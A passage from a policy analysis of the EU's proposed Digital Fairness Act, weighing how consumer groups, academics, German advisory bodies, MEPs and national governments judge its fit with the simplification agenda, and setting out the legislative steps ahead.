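None of these responses claims that the DFA and the simplification agenda conflict. In BEUC's *Consumer concerns on Digital Omnibus* (2026), a letter to the governments' representatives in Brussels, Reyna argued that simplification "should also be designed to benefit consumers". On this understanding, the DFA is itself a kind of simplification, because being able to cancel in two clicks makes life simpler for customers. Reyna also asked the representatives to keep the browser signal for the sake of "the credibility of the simplification agenda itself", but the Council deleted it from its draft six days later.

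The weakness of this position is that it barely accounts for the work traders must do. A cancellation button saves customers time, but the trader has to build it, connect it to the billing system and keep it working.

### The off switch and the cookie banner

Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi) is less satisfied with the DFA than BEUC was on the eve of its publication. She credits the Commission's team with "years of serious work" and welcomes the blacklist for setting clear boundaries, but objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. She asks why the EU, if it can ban some manipulative designs outright, only requires an off switch for features that companies test and refine to keep people online. She finds the Commission's reasons for rejecting a default-off rule hard to accept, especially as 58% of consultation respondents who wanted EU action preferred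 opt-in.

BEUC made a similar point about the Commission's omnibus proposal, which would let people object when developers train AI on their data. BEUC expects the forms and menus to deter most people from objecting. In both cases, the law gives people a right, but the company that designs the process for using it would prefer that they didn't.

She also argues that companies turned cookie consent into an obstacle course, and that people's annoyance then became an argument against EU privacy law. She predicts that the same could happen with off switches. Inconvenient controls would frustrate users, industry would blame Brussels, and someone would suggest weakening the rules and "call it 'simplification'". Ströbele Romero also warned, on the day of the proposal, that one of its rules could become the new cookie banner in practice.

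BEUC blames "cookie fatigue" on confusing and misleading banners rather than on the requirement to ask for consent. Users' annoyance still helped the case for looser consent rules in the Digital Omnibus, but governments dropped the browser signal, which would have done the most to reduce that annoyance.

The comparison with cookie banners is weaker on why users are interrupted. EU law forbids most cookies until the user agrees, so a website that wants to track its visitors has to interrupt them to ask. But Article 17 of the DFA allows autoplay to run until the user objects, which gives a video app little reason to ask. The more likely problem is that few people will find the setting that turns autoplay off.

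Someone who opens 20 unfamiliar websites a week could see more than 1,000 banners a year. The same person might use ten apps with streaks, autoplay or endless scrolling, and would need to choose a setting only once in each if the app remembered it for as long as the account existed. Making those ten decisions would be a nuisance, but hardly enough to discredit a law.

The default-off rule that EDRi and BEUC prefer would resemble cookie banners more closely than an off switch would. If autoplay started switched off, app companies would have a strong motive to ask users to turn it on, and to ask again after they declined. The DFA's blacklist would forbid repeated attempts to reverse a user's decision, which should limit these requests. But data protection law also required freely given consent, and many websites still made refusing harder than accepting because authorities were slow to stop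 them. A default-off rule would protect more people than an off switch, but it would lead to more prompts and depend on enforcement at least as much.

The Commission's milder rule could weaken the law in another way. If only 3% of users turned off endless scrolling, companies would probably cite the figure as proof that people like it, and a future Commission looking for rules to cut might agree. But the other 97% may just as easily never have seen the switch. Legislators could prepare for the companies' argument by requiring large services to publish how many users saw the switch as well as how many used it, although this would add a reporting duty.

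The remedy BEUC wanted for cookies would also work here. A single phone setting that every app had to obey would replace ten switches. Governments would probably be hard to persuade, since the Council deleted the browser signal.

### A general clause with a list that can grow

Anne-Lise Sibony, Fabrizio Esposito, Cristiana Santos and Cecilia Isola assessed the proposal on the day it appeared. They think it puts "many valuable ideas into legal language" but have doubts about its scope and coherence. They object that the title hides the act's offline rules, a complaint that bears on the dispute over simplification. They would put any extra emphasis on the digital part in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law.

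Their preferred name, "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation", would make it clearer that much of the proposal is a new edition of a 2005 law. The Commission chose a title that emphasises the new rules, and then had to defend itself against the charge of adding yet another digital act. A furniture shop with no website also has little reason to suspect from the title that the act concerns it. The shop would already know most of the rules, but it would have to look them up in a different text.

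The scholars also see value in writing settled interpretations into the law. Lawyers would then have less to look up. Today they have to read the directive, the national law that implements it, the Commission's guidance and the court rulings. The change would simplify the law, though mostly for legal professionals and the companies that hire them.

In an earlier article, *Back to the Future-Proof*, they had already proposed letting the Commission update the blacklist. If that power covered the whole list, as they now suggest, the law could treat a trick the same way whether a trader used it online or in a shop.

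A general clause with an updatable list can make for simpler law. The clause covers new tricks that nobody foresaw, while the list covers the common ones, so a designer can quickly check ten entries before asking a lawyer about anything else. When a new trick spreads, the Commission can add it to a list that traders already know.

Until now, the EU has mostly dealt with deceptive design by adding provisions to one law after another, including the DSA and the Consumer Rights Directive's chapter on financial contracts. Some of those additions might have been unnecessary if the Commission had been able to update the UCPD's list of banned practices.

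Traders can object that a short law can still be unpredictable. Suppose a shop rebuilds its checkout in March and the Commission blacklists one of the new designs in September. The shop has to redo the work, even though the law has grown by only one line. A general clause is unpredictable in a different way, because nobody knows for certain what it forbids until a court decides.

BEUC has used a version of this argument itself. The Digital Omnibus would let the Commission use an implementing act, a measure for technical details, to decide when coded data stops being personal. BEUC warned that "frequent or fragmented adjustments" would create legal uncertainty for consumers, businesses and authorities. It distinguishes implementing acts from delegated acts like those in the DFA, because Parliament can block delegated acts. That answers the worry about democratic control, but a company planning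 next year's website faces much the same uncertainty under either procedure.

Legislators could keep the list and reduce the problem by scheduling updates, for example every two years, and giving traders at least six months to adapt. The Commission would then react more slowly to new tricks, but the general ban would still apply to them in the meantime.

The DSA Observatory wanted to change the general clause as well. In May 2026 it proposed replacing "professional diligence" with "digital professional diligence", a standard that a trader would breach by exploiting the imbalance of knowledge and power between companies and users online. It also wanted the definition of commercial practices to cover every design and influence that consumers encounter online. Such a clause would cover more than any list, but it would be harder to apply. Almost every online company knows more than its customers,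 and courts would need years to settle when using that knowledge becomes exploitation. The clause would also create a separate digital standard, whereas Sibony and colleagues want the same rules online and offline.

### Commentators on whether the programmes are compatible

*A Moratorium on EU Digital Legislation Is Not a Solution* (2026), published before the DFA proposal, makes the fullest argument that the DFA fits a simplification agenda. It is a reply by Germany's Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (SVRV), which advises the justice and consumer ministry, to an expert commission set up by the economics ministry. In April 2026 the commission recommended a moratorium on EU digital legislation to give businesses "regulatory breathing space", and advised the German government not to support the DFA.

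The expert commission had divided laws into those that promote competition, such as the Digital Markets Act, and those that mainly create bureaucracy, such as the EU's data protection law. The council rejects this division, arguing that consumer law also promotes competition. It says companies should win customers with good products and prices, but manipulation can let a company take customers from a competitor that is better at its trade.

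The council's most practical argument is that a moratorium would bind only the EU. National parliaments could still pass their own rules on influencers, in-game purchases and subscriptions, so companies might face a greater variety of rules during the "breathing space" than before it. The argument is persuasive, but it applies only to firms that sell across borders.

The council also claims that the DFA "is not about introducing additional bureaucratic burdens or reporting obligations". The published text only partly supports this. It seems to contain few duties to report to authorities, but labels on influencers' posts and reminders before renewals count as paperwork in the Commission's broad sense of the word.

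The council accepts lighter reporting duties for small companies but opposes weaker consumer rights, because customers of small shops would then have less protection and might prefer large ones. It suggests adjusting the rules to the risk a practice creates rather than to the size of the company. Small shops could answer that few customers compare legal rights before making a small purchase, and that compliance costs affect every shop.

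Christoph Busch, who chairs the council and was a main author of its statement, was also among the academics who commented on the proposal in November, so the two sources are not fully independent. According to a summary by the Science Media Center, which published the comments, the academics think the act could combine consumer protection, competition and legal certainty if authorities enforce it consistently.

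In February, the French news site Electron Libre (2026) called it a "paradox" that the more Brussels promised to reduce the regulatory burden, the more it considered measures that intervene in digital companies' business models and the design of their services. The site expected the DFA to include large-scale age verification, which the Commission has since left to its proposal on children. The observation still fits the off switch and the limits on loot boxes, which change products rather than paperwork.

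"Yet even as Brussels promises simplification, it plans another regulation," wrote Jitse Goutbeek of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, on 19 November 2025, the day the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus. He still argued for a strong DFA in the same article. The SVRV and Electron Libre also answer somewhat different questions, because a law can replace differing national rules and still interfere more deeply with how companies make money.

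### First reactions in Parliament

Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP who coordinates Renew Europe's work in the committee on the internal market and consumer protection, welcomed the proposal on 11 November and backed action against subscription traps and pre-ticked extras. But she called the EU's digital rules "overly complex and often unclear or even contradictory" and wants the DFA to remove overlaps, for instance on dark patterns. Renew Europe promised to keep the law "simple and enforceable".

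In a press release from her party, SPÖ (2026), the Austrian social democrat Elisabeth Grossmann focused on what consumers would gain and did not mention companies' costs. She described passengers who claim compensation for a cancelled flight and get stuck with a chatbot until they give up, and she singled out the right to reach a human as important progress. She also said large platforms had had enough time to protect their users voluntarily.

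Her political group, the Socialists and Democrats, had published its position three weeks earlier, on 22 October. The group listed eight aims, including action on addictive design, unfair personalisation and video games. It also asked for a "proportionate, and innovation-friendly approach" and for coherence with other digital laws. Liberals and social democrats can therefore both campaign for coherence, while liberals delete provisions and social democrats add exceptions and cross-references.

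Parliament as a whole has already supported stronger protection for minors. On 26 November 2025 it voted by 483 to 92, with 86 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling on the Commission to use the DFA for this purpose, according to *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. Christel Schaldemose, the Danish social democrat who led the work on the resolution, wants it to guide the DFA. Nearly three quarters of those voting supported it, so the rules on loot boxes and virtual currencies for minors look fairly safe. The vote is a poor guide to whether the duties that protect adults will survive, and most of the argument about costs is about those duties.

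More than 200 non-profit groups urged the Commission to propose an "ambitious" act (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). Days later, in March 2026, business associations asked for a pause. The centre-right EPP, Parliament's largest group, will matter more than either appeal. Liberals and social democrats together hold fewer than a third of the seats, so a majority almost certainly needs EPP votes, and the EPP has pressed for looser data rules in the omnibus negotiations.

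### National governments

Governments come to the DFA with earlier commitments to several different goals. According to the European Parliament's briefing, in May 2024 the Council asked the Commission and member states for policies that encourage influencers to behave responsibly, with particular attention to minors. In February 2026, ministers asked for both action on gaps in consumer law and simplification in a single set of conclusions.

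In Germany, one ministry's experts recommended opposing the DFA and another's recommended supporting it. The Bundestag, the German parliament, had already called on the government in December 2025 to press for a general ban on dark patterns, which Article 10 of the proposal would provide. On the day the proposal came out, German newspaper and magazine publishers called it a "dangerous restriction" of their business models, according to the news service epd medien (2026). The government could satisfy the Bundestag by supporting Article 10 and still resist the rules on subscriptions or advertising.

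The larger countries have considerable influence because the Council decides by qualified majority. At least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree. Germany and France together account for about a third of that population, so they could block the DFA with the support of two medium-sized countries. Both opposed the browser signal, but France is unlikely to oppose the rules on influencers because it already has a national law on them.

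### The next steps

The proposal will go through the ordinary legislative procedure as 2026/0356 (COD). In Parliament, the committee in which Hahn is a coordinator is the natural choice to lead, and it held a hearing on the plan in January 2026. The lead committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts a report and negotiates with the other groups. Members then table amendments and vote, and Parliament settles the mandate for its negotiators.

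National parliaments have eight weeks after receiving the proposal in all official EU languages to object that national law could achieve the same aims equally well. Few such objections have stopped an EU proposal, and this proposal mostly re-enacts rules the EU already harmonised in 2005.

Officials from the 27 governments examine the text at the same time. Ireland holds the Council presidency until December 2026, so most of this work will fall to Lithuania in the first half of 2027 and Greece in the second. Trilogues can begin once Parliament and the Council have their positions. If these talks continued until the European elections in June 2029, the next Parliament would have to decide whether to continue work on the text. After an agreement and the final votes, the regulation would enter into force and apply a year later.

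The data half of the Digital Omnibus is about a year ahead of the DFA. If it passes first, the DFA's negotiators can write the ban on repeated requests to match the Omnibus's waiting period for cookie banners.
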